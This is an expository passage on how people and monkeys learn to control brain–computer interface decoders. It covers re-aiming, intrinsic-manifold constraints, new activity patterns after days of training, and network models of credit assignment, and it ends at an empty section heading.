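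The task closely resembled the monkeys' reversed task. A target appeared at the top or bottom of the screen, and after a delay she attempted to move her wrist toward it. The experimenters used ten attempts in each direction to choose the neuron that best distinguished the two. That neuron's firing rate then determined where the cursor appeared, first under the ordinary rule and then under the reversed one. She did this on eight days, and the experimenters repeated the selection each day.

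Her success rate under the ordinary rule averaged 0.89. Under the reversed rule, it was 0.21 over the first two sessions and the first block of the third. During this time she said she was still mostly attempting to move toward the target, while also trying other things, such as faster movements. Toward the end of that block, she reported the best strategy was to attempt the opposite movement. From then on, her success rate was 0.84.

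These numbers are close to what a change of aim alone would produce, so they leave little for individual-neuron learning to explain. The threshold was the same under both rules, and under the ordinary rule the neuron's firing fell on the wrong side of it in 11% of trials. She should therefore have succeeded in about 11% of the reversed trials if she had always attempted to move toward the target, and in about 89% if she had always attempted the opposite movement.

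The activity of the untrained neurons is consistent with her account. After she found the strategy, 91 of the 281 untrained neurons distinguished between the two targets under the ordinary rule, and 80 of those 91 switched preference under the reversed rule. In the last four sessions, the experimenters mixed blocks of the two rules in random order, and she still did well. Someone who has only changed strategy can easily switch back and forth in this way. In an account from Caltech, where the team worked, Christopoulos compares it to switching between a mouse and a trackpad that scroll in opposite directions. The hand movements are equally familiar on both, and the user only has to remember which direction to use.

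This case was like the reversed toy decoder, but with a real neuron and a user who could explain what she was doing. When the output was "up", she was attempting to move her wrist down.

Sakellaridi and colleagues then tested her with two neurons over 15 sessions. They plotted each trial as a point whose coordinates were the two firing rates, and drew a straight line through the plot. To succeed, she had to produce a point on one side of the line for one target and on the other side for the other. They chose a line that gave her only about a 50% chance of success if she attempted to move toward the displayed targets, but that separated her attempts toward two other targets well. She succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 88% under the ordinary rule.

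In one of these sessions, the activity she produced when target 1 appeared matched her earlier attempts toward target 3, and the activity for target 4 matched her attempts toward target 7. She said she was mostly aiming in those directions. The activity of 20 untrained neurons most often matched the same two directions. Across all 15 sessions, when the trained neurons' activity matched a substitute target, the untrained neurons' activity matched the same target about half the time, which was about as often as the two groups agreed during calibration.

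### A rule that no aim could satisfy

Changing her aim was always enough to succeed in these tasks, so they could not show whether she was also capable of individual-neuron learning. Sakellaridi and colleagues therefore looked for a line for which no aim would work. During calibration she had attempted wrist movements in eight directions. For each direction, a search program calculated the share of trials (at most 0.5) that fell on the less populated side of a candidate line. It looked for the line that maximized the sum of these eight shares. If the sum reached its maximum of 4, half of each direction's trials would fall on each side, and no aim would do better than chance.

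The lines it found were not quite that good. In each of the six sessions, one of the two targets still had an aim that worked, and she succeeded in 87% of trials with that target. With the other target, her success rate fell from 89% under the ordinary rule to 50%. In one session, the best of the eight directions would have given her about 65% with this target, but she stayed near 50%. She said she tried different directions but found none that helped.

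This is good evidence that her earlier successes depended on having a suitable aim available. She used the same brain area and the same kind of rule but did well with only one of the two targets. The experiment could not rule out every possible aim, though. The experimenters had only six calibration trials for each direction and had not measured how the neurons responded to different speeds, levels of effort or directions in between. Hwang and colleagues had warned that one can be sure re-aiming cannot solve a decoder only if one knows every pattern the brain area can already produce.

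### How far her reports settle the matter

If trained and untrained neurons all switch preference, the cause might be a change of aim or a change in the whole network that leaves the aim the same. Sakellaridi and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings fit either explanation. Her reports favour a change of aim, because she said she was attempting the opposite movement and her success rate rose when she reported finding the strategy.

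But a person can be wrong about what they are doing. Experiments on ordinary reaching can measure part of this error. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, participants tapped a touch screen to show where they would aim, then reached. The difference between the reported aim and the actual reach revealed learning they were unaware of. The experimenters could not make this comparison with the woman's paralysed wrist, and they also had no direct way to check that she was using only her wrist.

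She also gave her reports after each trial, when she had already seen whether she had succeeded, and this could have influenced what she remembered attempting. Being asked for a direction every time may have encouraged her to look for a solution in terms of directions. The untrained neurons are a useful check because their activity did not depend on what she said afterwards. Together, her reports and the neurons' activity are strong evidence that she mainly re-aimed, but they could easily miss a small amount of individual-neuron learning.

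Her reports tell us less about the rule she could not solve. They show that she looked for another aim, but not that individual-neuron learning was impossible. Sakellaridi and colleagues reply that any changes she was unaware of still failed to solve the task. That is true for the short time she had. Sessions lasted about an hour and included 72 trials under this rule. Each session had its own calibration and its own line, so she could not practise one such rule for several days, as Monkey P had done with its shuffled decoder. Sakellaridi says in Caltech's account that the area probably needs more training time to produce new patterns.

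*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* (Guan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence from longer practice by the same woman. She attempted to move individual fingers over ten sessions while the researchers recorded from the same brain region. A decoder identified the correct finger in 86% of trials, and 70% of its errors were confusions between the middle and ring fingers or between the ring and little fingers. The activity patterns for these fingers did not become more distinct with practice, although that would have reduced the errors. But this decoder was fitted to her natural activity and already worked well, so she had much less need to produce new patterns than under the unsolvable rule. Both studies also involve only one person and one brain area, and other people or areas may have different limits.

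## Which decoders cannot be learned quickly

The woman failed the wrist task when no aim could satisfy the rule, possibly because success required activity patterns that her brain area could not produce within an hour. To test that explanation, experimenters need to know which patterns a group of neurons normally produces. They can then build some decoders that the existing patterns can control and others that would require new patterns.

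### The patterns a population normally produces

In the two-neuron example, the rates were r₁ = 15 + 5u and r₂ = 15 − 5u. One neuron always gains what the other loses, so whatever velocity u the user intends,

r₁ + r₂ = 30

On a graph with one neuron's rate on each axis, all the natural patterns lie on a single straight line. The graph has room for many other patterns, such as both neurons firing at 20, but no intention produces them. Now take the decoder

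v = (r₁ + r₂ − 30)/10

Its output is zero for every intended velocity, so re-aiming cannot help. To move the cursor right, the user would have to make both neurons fire more at the same time, and they cannot learn this from a cursor that doesn't move. The reversed decoder, (r₂ − r₁)/10, looks just as arbitrary, but the user can control it with patterns on the line. The earlier exchange of weights between a "right" neuron and an "up" neuron is an intermediate case, because natural patterns could still move the cursor, but only along one diagonal.

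A graph of the firing rates of 90 neurons would need 90 axes. But neurons share inputs and influence one another, so their rates tend to rise and fall together in a limited number of ways. The natural patterns therefore lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) call this surface the intrinsic manifold in *Neural constraints on learning*.

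They located it with factor analysis, a statistical method that separates the variation neurons share from the variation peculiar to each one. The method assumes that

r = μ + Λz + ε

Here r is the list of firing rates, μ holds their averages, and z is a short list of hidden quantities called factors. The table Λ gives the amount by which each factor raises or lowers each neuron's rate, and ε is noise that is independent from neuron to neuron. It follows that the covariances between neurons are given by

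cov(r) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains the variance of each neuron's private noise and no covariances. Anything that makes two neurons vary together must therefore appear in Λ. An algorithm finds the Λ and Ψ that make the recorded data most probable, and the manifold consists of all the patterns μ + Λz. In the two-neuron example, μ is (15, 15), Λ is (5, −5), and the single factor is u. But the algorithm works only from the firing rates, so its factors come without labels such as "intends right".

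### Two kinds of shuffle

Sadtler and colleagues recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex of two monkeys, J and L. A unit was all the spikes picked up by one electrode, which could come from several neurons. Each day began with about 80 calibration trials, in which the monkey watched the cursor move, controlled it, or did some of each. The experimenters used these trials to estimate a ten-dimensional manifold and to fit a decoder that the monkey could immediately use well.

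The decoder first reduced the activity of the roughly 90 units to ten factors, then turned those factors into a cursor velocity. In a within-manifold perturbation, the experimenters shuffled the ten factors before the second step. The monkey's usual patterns of activity across the units could still control the cursor, but each pattern now moved it differently. In an outside-manifold perturbation, they shuffled the units before the first step, so full control required the units to vary together in ways they normally did not.

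A random shuffle could easily have been trivial or hopeless to learn, so the experimenters tested millions of candidates on that day's activity. They kept those that turned the cursor's initial push by a moderate angle, typically between 20° and 44°, for every target. They also required that the cursor keep some speed under each candidate. Natural patterns therefore still had some effect on the cursor under every outside-manifold decoder, so none was as extreme as the sum decoder.

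Monkey J used the changed decoder for 600 trials and monkey L for 400, with no signal that it had changed. For each session, the experimenters scored learning from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (full recovery), using the success rate and the time to reach the target in the best block of 50 trials.

The monkeys generally regained good control in 42 within-manifold sessions but generally did not in 54 outside-manifold sessions. The difference in the learning score was significant for each monkey. When the two measures are considered separately, the time to reach the target improved significantly more under within-manifold perturbations in both monkeys, but the success rate did so only in monkey J.

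The monkeys' performance after the original decoder returned supports the same conclusion. A monkey that has adapted to a changed decoder should briefly do worse with the original. Performance dipped after within-manifold sessions, with little sign of a dip after outside-manifold sessions, although this difference was significant only in monkey J.

Sadtler and colleagues left out sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the changed decoder. For monkey J, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions and 2 of 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped because the task was too hard, the published difference between outside-manifold and within-manifold sessions is too small.

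### Ruling out simpler reasons for failure

The experimenters checked whether outside-manifold decoders were harder to learn for some other reason. They found that within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders initially hurt performance equally, lay at similar angles to the original decoder, and required similar changes in the units' preferred directions. Hand movements were also minimal under both.

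Outside-manifold decoders might also have been harder to learn because the monkey had more possible solutions to search through. For monkey J, the outside-manifold perturbations shuffled 39 units on average, while the within-manifold ones shuffled only ten factors. For monkey L, the experimenters put the most active units into ten equal groups and shuffled whole groups, so both kinds of perturbation had the same number of possible arrangements (3,628,800). Monkey L still learned the within-manifold decoders better.

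The size of the required change in preferred directions did not predict learning even among decoders of the same kind. A decoder's difficulty depended on how the units had to vary together, so examining them one at a time did not reveal it.

Practice time may explain why these results seem to conflict with Monkey P's mastery of a shuffled decoder. Monkey P had days of practice, whereas monkeys J and L had a single session with each decoder. Ganguly and Carmena also did not choose their shuffle by its relation to a manifold, so Monkey P's existing neural patterns may have been more useful for controlling the shuffled decoder.

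### Does the manifold depend on the calibration task?

The manifold is estimated from about a minute of activity in a simple task. A monkey that climbed or peeled fruit during calibration would probably show more kinds of joint activity. Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, mention the possibility that neural activity looks low-dimensional partly because the experiments are low-dimensional. If so, the monkey may already have been able to produce some of the patterns "outside the manifold".

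Sadtler and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated the number of dimensions, but argue that this would have made the difference they found harder to detect. If the true manifold is larger, some decoders labelled outside-manifold were really within it, and the monkeys should have found those easy to learn. Overestimating the manifold would mislabel some outside-manifold decoders as within-manifold, and those would be hard to learn. Either mistake makes the two groups look more alike, yet the experiment still found a clear difference. The team also suggests that an underestimate explains why monkeys readily learned a few of the supposedly outside-manifold decoders.

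Using exactly ten dimensions probably mattered little. When the experimenters tested models with 2 to 30 dimensions on data held back from the fit, the best number varied from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8. On 78 of 88 days, the ten-dimensional model predicted the held-back data about as well as the best model.

This reply is enough to defend the comparison between the two groups, but it does not show that the manifold includes every activity pattern the motor cortex can produce. Failure with one outside-manifold decoder is therefore weaker evidence than the difference across 96 sessions.

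### Old patterns put to new uses

Patterns on the manifold are not all equally available either. Suppose the experimenter halves the two-neuron decoder's sensitivity:

v = (r₁ − r₂)/20

The user's full-speed pattern, 20 and 10, now moves the cursor at half speed. Rates of 25 and 5 would restore full speed. They also add up to 30, so this pattern is on the manifold, but the user has never produced it. The question is whether the user can learn to produce such new patterns or only learns to use old ones in new ways.

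In 2018, Golub and colleagues studied within-manifold sessions from three monkeys, including J and L. Galgali and Mante explain in *Set in one's thoughts* that the best strategy would have been to produce new patterns suited to the changed decoder. The monkeys instead reused their existing patterns and associated them with different targets.

To show this, Golub and colleagues compared the last 50 trials with the original decoder with the 50 best trials after learning. For each pattern produced after learning, they measured the distance to the most similar patterns from before. The distances were about as large as expected if the overall repertoire had not changed, and much smaller than the best strategy would have produced. A pattern that the monkey had produced for a target on the left might now appear for one at the top.

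This strategy is slower. In one session, the monkey initially hit every target, taking 0.88 seconds on average. The new decoder cut its success rate to 18%, and practice brought it back to 100%, but the monkey still took an average of 1.88 seconds per target. It would seem to have recovered completely if judged by success rate alone.

The monkeys may not have tried very hard to go faster, since they earned juice for any target they reached within 7.5 seconds. Galgali and Mante acknowledge that one cannot fully rule out a lack of motivation, but they point out that of the many ways to reassign the old patterns, the monkeys chose those that gave the most accurate movements. This makes it unlikely that the monkeys had settled for the first way that worked. One would also expect a fixed repertoire if the monkeys were re-aiming, although these recordings do not show what they intended.

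### New patterns after days of training

These limits become less strict with longer practice. The abstract of *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), from a project led by Emily Oby, reports that new patterns of activity emerged and caused new behaviour. A patent application, *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

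Two monkeys worked on one outside-manifold decoder at a time for between 6 and 16 days. Instead of giving them the final decoder straight away, the experimenters led them to it through a series of mixtures:

D_step = (1 − a/5) D_original + (a/5) D_final

The value of a went from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 as the monkey improved, and then the final decoder took over.

The sum decoder shows why steps might help. Mixing it with the original two-neuron decoder at a = 4 gives

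v = (r₁ + 0.6 r₂ − 24)/10

When the user intends to move right at full speed, neurons 1 and 2 fire at 20 and 10, and the cursor moves at 0.2. This is slow, but the user has some control and can see which changes help. If neuron 2 stays at 15 instead of falling to 10, the speed rises to 0.5. With the pure sum decoder, the user would have to discover this change starting with no control.

Both the steps and spreading them over several days seem to have mattered. According to the patent application, monkeys that practised the final decoder for several days without the steps learned inconsistently, and going through all the steps in one day was not effective. Even with both, progress had dips and rebounds, as it often does when people learn a skill.

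To detect new patterns, the experimenters calculated the cursor velocity that the final decoder would give for each pattern the monkey had produced with the original decoder. They drew a boundary around 95% of these velocities and called it the speed limit. If the monkey later moved the cursor faster than the limit in some direction, it must have used a pattern outside its earlier repertoire. For the sum decoder, the limit would be zero, so any movement beyond the effects of noise would mean that the monkey had produced a new pattern.

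The boundary left out 5% of the original velocities, so a monkey could exceed it just by using its most extreme old patterns more often. But the velocities moved progressively farther beyond the boundary over the days, and the results held when the boundary enclosed all the original velocities. The farther a monkey's patterns went beyond the boundary, the more its progress toward the targets improved (correlation 0.40).

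Some of the new patterns were like rates of 25 and 5 in the toy example, stronger than before but still on the manifold. Others were like 20 and 20, with the units varying together in a new way. The monkeys relied on different kinds for different targets. Exceeding the speed limit therefore doesn't show that an animal has left its manifold.

The speed limit covers only what the monkeys did with the original decoder. Aaron Batista, one of the project's supervisors, therefore goes too far in the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* when he says the researchers knew from the outset that the monkeys lacked the patterns the task required. The monkeys improved slowly over days, which makes it less likely that they had stumbled on a pattern from some other activity, but a recording from one task cannot rule that out.

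### Patterns in the wrong order

A monkey may be able to produce every activity pattern a decoder requires, but not in the required order. Activity in the motor cortex follows typical paths over time. If it normally passes through patterns A, B and then C, the monkey may be unable to produce the same patterns in reverse.

*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), a later study from the same collaboration, challenged monkeys to break these natural time courses, in some cases by running them backward. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway*, the results are evidence that activity has to follow specific sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes more cautiously that the time courses cannot change rapidly. Her wording leaves room for change with practice, which seems wise because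 monkeys did learn outside-manifold decoders when they had several days.

The timing of neural activity is somewhat flexible even in the short run. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, studied people making cursor movements that lasted from a fraction of a second to several seconds. During the long movements, participants could sustain their motor cortex activity, in effect pausing it partway along its path, but this doesn't mean they could reverse it.

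### What makes a pattern hard to reach

We can tell from the manifold which patterns are hard to learn, but not why. Feulner and Clopath looked for the reason by simulating the experiment with an artificial network whose internal connections could change. When every simulated neuron received a correct signal about how its own activity should change, the network learned both kinds of decoder equally well. When they added moderate noise to this signal, the network learned within-manifold decoders better.

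A brain has to work out the correct signal itself, because the user sees only the cursor's error and not each neuron's share of it. Feulner and Clopath's network could estimate these shares by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movements. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as fifty for within-manifold decoders, but the method failed for outside-manifold decoders unless the simulation changed the decoder in steps. The sum decoder is the extreme case because its cursor never moves, which leaves no movements to compare with the activity. On this account, the monkeys failed because they could not tell which changes would help.

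A 2026 simulation traces the difficulty to how hard it is for inputs to push a network's activity in the directions a decoder reads. The simulated network's internal connections, which carry activity from one state to the next, are fixed. It learns only by changing the inputs that push activity away from the path those connections would produce. A small input can easily push activity in some directions but barely moves it in others. How easily inputs can push activity in a given direction is called that direction's controllability. The directions read by the within-manifold decoders overlapped with the most controllable directions 71% as much as the original decoder's did, and those read by the outside-manifold decoders only 29% as much. After the same amount of practice, the network had typically recovered 90% of its lost accuracy with the within-manifold decoders and 40% with the outside-manifold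 decoders.

This model also offers a partial explanation for the large differences among within-manifold decoders in the monkey experiments, which had no consistent explanation. A statistical model based on controllability and on how much the feedback-driven part of the network's activity had to change accounted for about half of the variation in learning speed. Models based on geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter. But the modellers measured that change in activity after the network had learned, so the explanation is partly in hindsight and would not yet let an experimenter predict which decoders a monkey will find hard.

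The most telling variation changed how many separate signals could steer the network. It learned outside-manifold decoders poorly with four signals but learned both kinds well with twelve, although its activity before the change was just as low-dimensional. A small manifold may therefore occur alongside whatever prevents learning without being the cause. The two simulations differ in which connections change, and neither is direct evidence about a monkey's brain. When the 2026 model's internal connections could change, it learned both kinds of decoder almost perfectly and reorganized its activity more than the monkeys did. This favours changes in the inputs as the explanation for learning within a session.

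A monkey's success with a decoder reveals little about how its network is organized, because the monkey may have re-aimed, reassigned old patterns in some other way or produced new ones. Failure is more informative when the same monkey masters another decoder that is equally disruptive at first, because poor motivation or general difficulty is then a less likely reason. The better explanation is that the network could not produce the required patterns in the time available, either because it lacked a usable error signal or because its inputs could not drive it to those patterns.

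Failure to learn a decoder quickly is evidence about which patterns of neural activity are available to the user, not about what those patterns represent. Sadtler and colleagues could use ten factors to predict which decoders the monkeys would struggle with, without knowing what any of the factors stood for. A designer could label a positive output from the sum decoder "intends right", but the user's inability to produce that output would be no evidence for or against the label.

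## Whether the brain adjusts single neurons or changes its aim

In the parietal experiments, a change of aim explained most of the learning. Researchers still disagree about the motor cortex, which most implanted interfaces read. Users may re-aim there too, or the brain may adjust the particular neurons whose decoder weights have become wrong.

Changing the decoder weights of only some neurons is a better test of whether the brain adjusts single neurons or changes its aim than reversing the whole decoder, which changes every neuron's weight in the same way. If the user only aims elsewhere, all the neurons should shift together. If the neurons whose weights changed shift more than the rest, the brain seems to have worked out which ones were causing the error. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* calls this credit assignment, the attribution of movement errors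 to particular neurons or connections. This would be hard to do, because the decoder reads only a few dozen of the millions of neurons in the motor cortex.

### Rotating the weights of some neurons

Jarosiewicz and colleagues ran this test with three monkeys that moved a cursor from the centre of a virtual cube to its corners. Their decoder gave each neuron an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled the arrow by the neuron's firing rate relative to its baseline, and added up the arrows to get the cursor's velocity. It used about 40 neurons per session, though some of these were small clusters of cells that the recordings could not separate. After a period of normal control, the experimenters rotated the arrows of a randomly chosen quarter or half of the neurons by 90° around a common axis.

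Suppose the task is two-dimensional, the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, and the experimenters rotate the directions the decoder assigns to half of the neurons by 90° counterclockwise. The unrotated half still pushes the cursor where the monkey aims, but the rotated half pushes it 90° to the left of that, so the cursor moves 45° off course. The monkey can correct this by aiming 45° clockwise of the target, but the two halves still push at right angles to each other, so the cursor moves at only √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 71%, of its normal speed.

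The brain could do better by treating the rotated neurons differently from the others. It could make their tuning shallower so that they contribute less, which Jarosiewicz and colleagues call re-weighting. Or it could restore full speed by changing their preferred directions to match the directions the decoder now assigns them, which they call re-mapping.

These strategies should look different in the recordings. When a monkey re-aims, every neuron's preferred direction, measured relative to the real target, appears to turn the same way as the perturbation. Re-mapping adds a further turn only in the rotated neurons. The experimenters measured tuning over the 200 milliseconds before the cursor reached the halfway point, so that the monkey had time to act on its plan but little time to correct visible errors.

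The recordings showed signs of all three strategies. Preferred directions shifted by an average of 6.4° when a quarter of the neurons had rotated arrows and 18.9° when half did. The rotated neurons shifted further than the others, by 4.6° in the first case and 5.6° in the second. Their tuning also became shallower by 0.84 spikes per second, while the unrotated neurons showed no significant change. The extra shift vanished after the original decoder returned, so a slow drift in the recordings is unlikely to explain it.

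Most of the change was therefore common to all the neurons, at least when half of the arrows had rotated. The difference between the groups was small, but it affected the cursor. At first, the rotated neurons pushed the cursor 59 millimetres off course by the end of a movement, and after practice they pushed it 52 millimetres off course. The monkeys were also far from mastering the task, so these sessions mainly show how learning begins. With half of the arrows rotated, the cursor's average deviation at the halfway point fell only from 15.8 to 12.7 millimetres.

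### Changes that take days

If neuron-specific learning is slow, a single session would show only its start. In *Distinct types of neural reorganization during long-term learning* (Journal of Neurophysiology, 2019), Zhou, Tien and colleagues followed learning for several weeks. Their decoder read 10 to 12 neurons, and they rotated the arrows for half of them by 75°. The difference between rotated and unrotated neurons emerged gradually over several days, while the unrotated neurons' preferred directions stopped changing after the first day. One would expect this if a quick change of aim removed most of the error and a slower process then adjusted the neurons responsible for the rest.

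In both of Zhou and colleagues' monkeys, the rotated neurons shifted more than the untrained neurons, which the decoder ignored. The unrotated neurons shifted more than the untrained ones in one monkey and less in the other. Being part of the decoder therefore had no consistent effect by itself, but having a wrong weight did.

Ganguly and colleagues (2011) reported that untrained neurons became less tuned to direction as monkeys practised with one decoder for days. Clancy and colleagues (2014) similarly found that, in mice, some untrained neurons that were moderately correlated with the rewarded ones were highly active early in learning but silent by the end. A simple change of aim would not explain these changes, because an untrained neuron should follow the new aim as closely as it followed the old one. The brain seems more likely to have gradually learned which neurons mattered.

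In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, Liu and Schieber randomly chose four neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and assigned one each to push the cursor right, left, up and down, regardless of the neurons' preferred directions. Two monkeys learned eight such sets in total, taking about two weeks per set. The monkeys succeeded in more than 80% of trials, but the experimenters had relaxed the rules, and the cursor's paths were 55 to 70% longer than with a joystick.

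Of the 26 trained neurons that were tuned in both tasks, 25 changed their preferred direction between joystick and brain control. In five of the eight sets, some trained neurons turned clockwise and others counterclockwise. Four neurons are too few to test statistically for a common rotation, so Liu and Schieber tested the untrained neurons instead. They found a significant common rotation in only one of the eight sets and concluded that re-aiming was uncommon.

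This is weaker evidence against re-aiming than it seems, because re-aiming need not rotate every aim by the same angle. Suppose a monkey aims left to go right but still aims up to go up. A neuron that preferred 80° now appears to prefer 100°, and one that preferred 100° appears to prefer 80°. Their preferred directions turn in opposite directions even though only the aim has changed. The comparison with a joystick is also complicated because tuning can change when a monkey stops using its arm, even with an ordinary decoder.

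On average, the trained neurons' preferred directions moved toward the directions assigned to them. This shift does not favour either single-neuron adjustment or a change of aim, because any successful strategy has to make the "right" neuron fire strongly enough relative to the "left" one to move the cursor right.

### A model in which only the aim changes

A network model published in 2025 shows how re-aiming could produce the extra shift in rotated neurons. The model was motivated by how quickly monkeys learn. They adapt to many decoders within a few hundred trials, although adjusting the motor cortex's trillions of connections by trial and error should be very slow. They could learn much faster by adjusting only a few quantities.

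The model represents the motor cortex as 256 randomly connected neurons, which receive input from another 256 neurons upstream. A short list of command variables, θ, sets the upstream neurons' firing rates. These variables could stand for the direction or speed of a movement, or for other features of a movement that the user plans, watches or imagines. Learning changes θ and leaves every connection as it was. For each target, the modellers look for the θ that minimizes

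|y* − y(θ)|² + γ E(θ)

Here y* is the desired cursor output and y(θ) is the output after the network has run for one second with the command θ. E(θ) is an effort cost based on the squared firing rates of the upstream neurons, and γ sets its weight. Without this cost, the model could reach almost any target with implausibly strong commands. The modellers chose the largest γ that still allowed good control of the original decoder.

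The two-neuron decoder shows how the best command can change one neuron more than another. Reversing only neuron 2's weight and adjusting the offset turns it into the sum decoder:

v = (r₁ + r₂ − 30)/10

Intending left or right cannot move this cursor. But suppose the user can also clench or relax a fist, and that clenching by an amount w raises both neurons' rates equally:

r₁ = 15 + 5u + 5w, r₂ = 15 − 5u + 5w

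The output now equals w. The least-effort way to move the cursor right at full speed is to leave u at zero and clench by 1, which gives rates of 20 and 20. Relaxing by 1 moves the cursor left, with rates of 10 and 10.

Before the change, neurons 1 and 2 fired at rates of 20 and 10 to move the cursor right, and 10 and 20 to move it left. Neuron 1 has kept the same relation to the cursor, while neuron 2's has reversed. The user has only replaced one intention with another, and the new intention affects both neurons equally. An experimenter would probably still conclude that the brain had found the one neuron with the altered weight and retuned it.

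The full model behaves similarly. The modellers simulated Zhou and colleagues' experiment 100 times, choosing at random which neurons to rotate. The rotated neurons shifted more than the others only when θ had more than two variables, even though the model had no way to adjust individual neurons. Two variables were enough to remove most of the cursor's error. The modellers therefore suggest that monkeys begin by changing a simple aim and refine it over days with more variables, which would explain why the difference between rotated and other neurons emerges slowly.

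Jarosiewicz and colleagues had checked whether aiming in some way other than a pure rotation could explain their result, and rejected the idea. Earlier analyses of this kind typically treated an aim only as a direction, so the fist in the toy example would not appear in them.

### Why some decoders need more variables

The model may also explain why monkeys are slow to learn outside-manifold decoders. During calibration, the monkey watches a cursor move in various directions on a flat screen, so the modellers let only two command variables vary. The patterns the network can produce with these two variables lie almost entirely on the manifold. They are enough to control most within-manifold decoders, but usually far from enough for outside-manifold ones.

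Freeing more variables adds patterns outside the manifold. With about 15 to 20 free variables, the typical outside-manifold decoder worked as well as a within-manifold decoder did with two. The monkey can't tell from calibration which of the extra variables will help, so it has to search many more possibilities. This search could take days even if no connection in the motor cortex has to change.

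The figure of 15 to 20 variables depends heavily on how the modellers connected the network, so it is not an estimate for a real monkey. Some other versions needed fewer than ten variables, and one trained only to make reaches failed even with many.

More generally, with enough variables, re-aiming could produce almost any firing pattern, and it would be hard to say how it differed from individual-neuron learning. The theory is informative only if the variables are few or can be identified separately, for example by finding that a monkey produces the same activity when it clenches its fist. The modellers deliberately leave open what the variables stand for.

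One prediction derived from re-aiming could have failed. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so a neuron resting at 5 spikes per second can rise by 20 but fall by only 5. The whole population therefore has more room to increase its activity than to decrease it. A changed decoder converts a population-wide increase into cursor movement in a particular direction, and a re-aiming monkey should be able to move the cursor fastest in that direction.

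In the model, the highest achievable speed toward a target fell as the angle between the target and this favoured direction grew (correlation −0.66). The modellers found a weaker form of the same relation in 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys (correlation −0.41), where the angle accounted for about 17% of the variation in speed. This supports the model, but other strategies might produce the same relation, because any monkey that reuses its existing patterns faces the same limit on firing rates, whether or not it does so by changing an intention.

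### Plans made before the cursor moves

A simulation can show that re-aiming would be enough, but not that monkeys do it. Activity recorded before a movement is more direct evidence, because a monkey that re-aims should already have the new aim in its plan.

Ferrea and colleagues, who found that parietal activity shifted with the monkeys' corrected aim, also examined planning. A target appeared for 0.3 seconds at one corner of a virtual cube and then vanished. The monkeys had to wait 0.4 to 1 second before moving the cursor. The 30° rotation began after 160 ordinary trials and lasted about 300 more.

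They read the plans by fitting a separate decoder to the waiting periods of the ordinary trials and applying it to the last 0.4 seconds of waiting in the rotated trials. The decoded plans in the motor and premotor cortex pointed to the side of the target that would offset the rotation. Trials in which the plan deviated more also tended to have a larger correction in the first 0.2 seconds of movement, when there was little time to react to the cursor.

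Untrained neurons in the same areas shifted too. During movement, they shifted 59% as much as the trained neurons in one monkey and 94% as much in the other. How neurons varied together hardly changed. We would expect both results if the monkeys were using existing activity patterns to make a different movement.

However, a uniform rotation is the easiest case for re-aiming. Shifting every aim by the same angle fully corrects every movement, so the brain gains nothing by adjusting neurons separately. The study is good evidence that monkeys change their plans within a session, but it does not show what happens when only some of the decoder's weights are wrong.

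This also does not show that the monkeys changed their aim deliberately. Ferrea and colleagues think much of the adaptation was automatic, because the cursor was visible throughout each movement and people in similar tasks often adapt without noticing. But they acknowledge that the waiting period may have given the monkeys time to use a deliberate strategy.

### What re-aiming leaves unexplained

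The 2025 model does not reproduce the loss of tuning that Ganguly and colleagues found in untrained neurons, or the shallower tuning that Jarosiewicz and colleagues found in rotated neurons. The toy example suggests that re-aiming could cause some losses. An untrained neuron that followed only left–right intention would lose its tuning once the user began clenching a fist instead of trying to move left or right. But the full model, with its random connections, showed no such selective loss.

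The model also fails to match some details of the rotation experiments. Its neurons shift by 30° to 60°, compared with 20° to 40° in the monkeys. As the number of variables grows, its unrotated neurons turn back toward their original preferred directions, whereas those in Zhou and colleagues' monkeys did not shift further after the first day. The modellers suggest that the monkeys may have settled for imperfect solutions. This is plausible because two variables already give fairly good control, but this explanation makes the model harder to test.

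Learning can also leave traces after the task is over. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a changed decoder and then return to the familiar one. The monkeys controlled the familiar decoder as well as before, but their neural activity suited the changed decoder better than it had before they learned it. If learning only meant choosing new commands, returning to the familiar decoder should have brought back the old commands and the old activity. The modellers can explain this result by assuming that the upstream neurons also carry a memory of recent tasks, but their simulations do not include one.

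A recent experiment in mice challenges the model's assumption that connections in the motor cortex stay fixed during fast learning. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) rewarded mice for moving a water spout toward their mouths by raising the activity of one neuron. Within 40 trials, that neuron's activity had roughly doubled, while the activity of most of its neighbours had changed little.

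After each session, the experimenters used light to activate groups of ten neurons and measured how nearby neurons responded. They repeated this with the same groups on consecutive days. When a neuron's activity had become more correlated with a group's during learning, the neuron also tended to respond more strongly when the experimenters activated that group. In simulations, this relation appeared when connections within the motor cortex changed, but not when only the inputs from other areas did.

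The relation was weak, with a correlation of 0.06 across about 82,000 pairings of a group and a neuron. This shows that connections changed with learning, but not how much of the learning those changes explain. The two maps were also made a day apart, so some of the change may have happened outside the practice session.

Even if local connections changed within minutes, the brain need not have singled out the rewarded neuron. Daie and colleagues expected stronger connections from neurons active late in a trial to neurons that became more active then, including the rewarded one, but did not find them. The clearest strengthening was among neurons active before the trial began. In their model, these neurons then drove the whole network harder. A few shared changes of this kind could raise the rewarded neuron's activity without a learning signal specific to that neuron.

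### Old meanings and new ones

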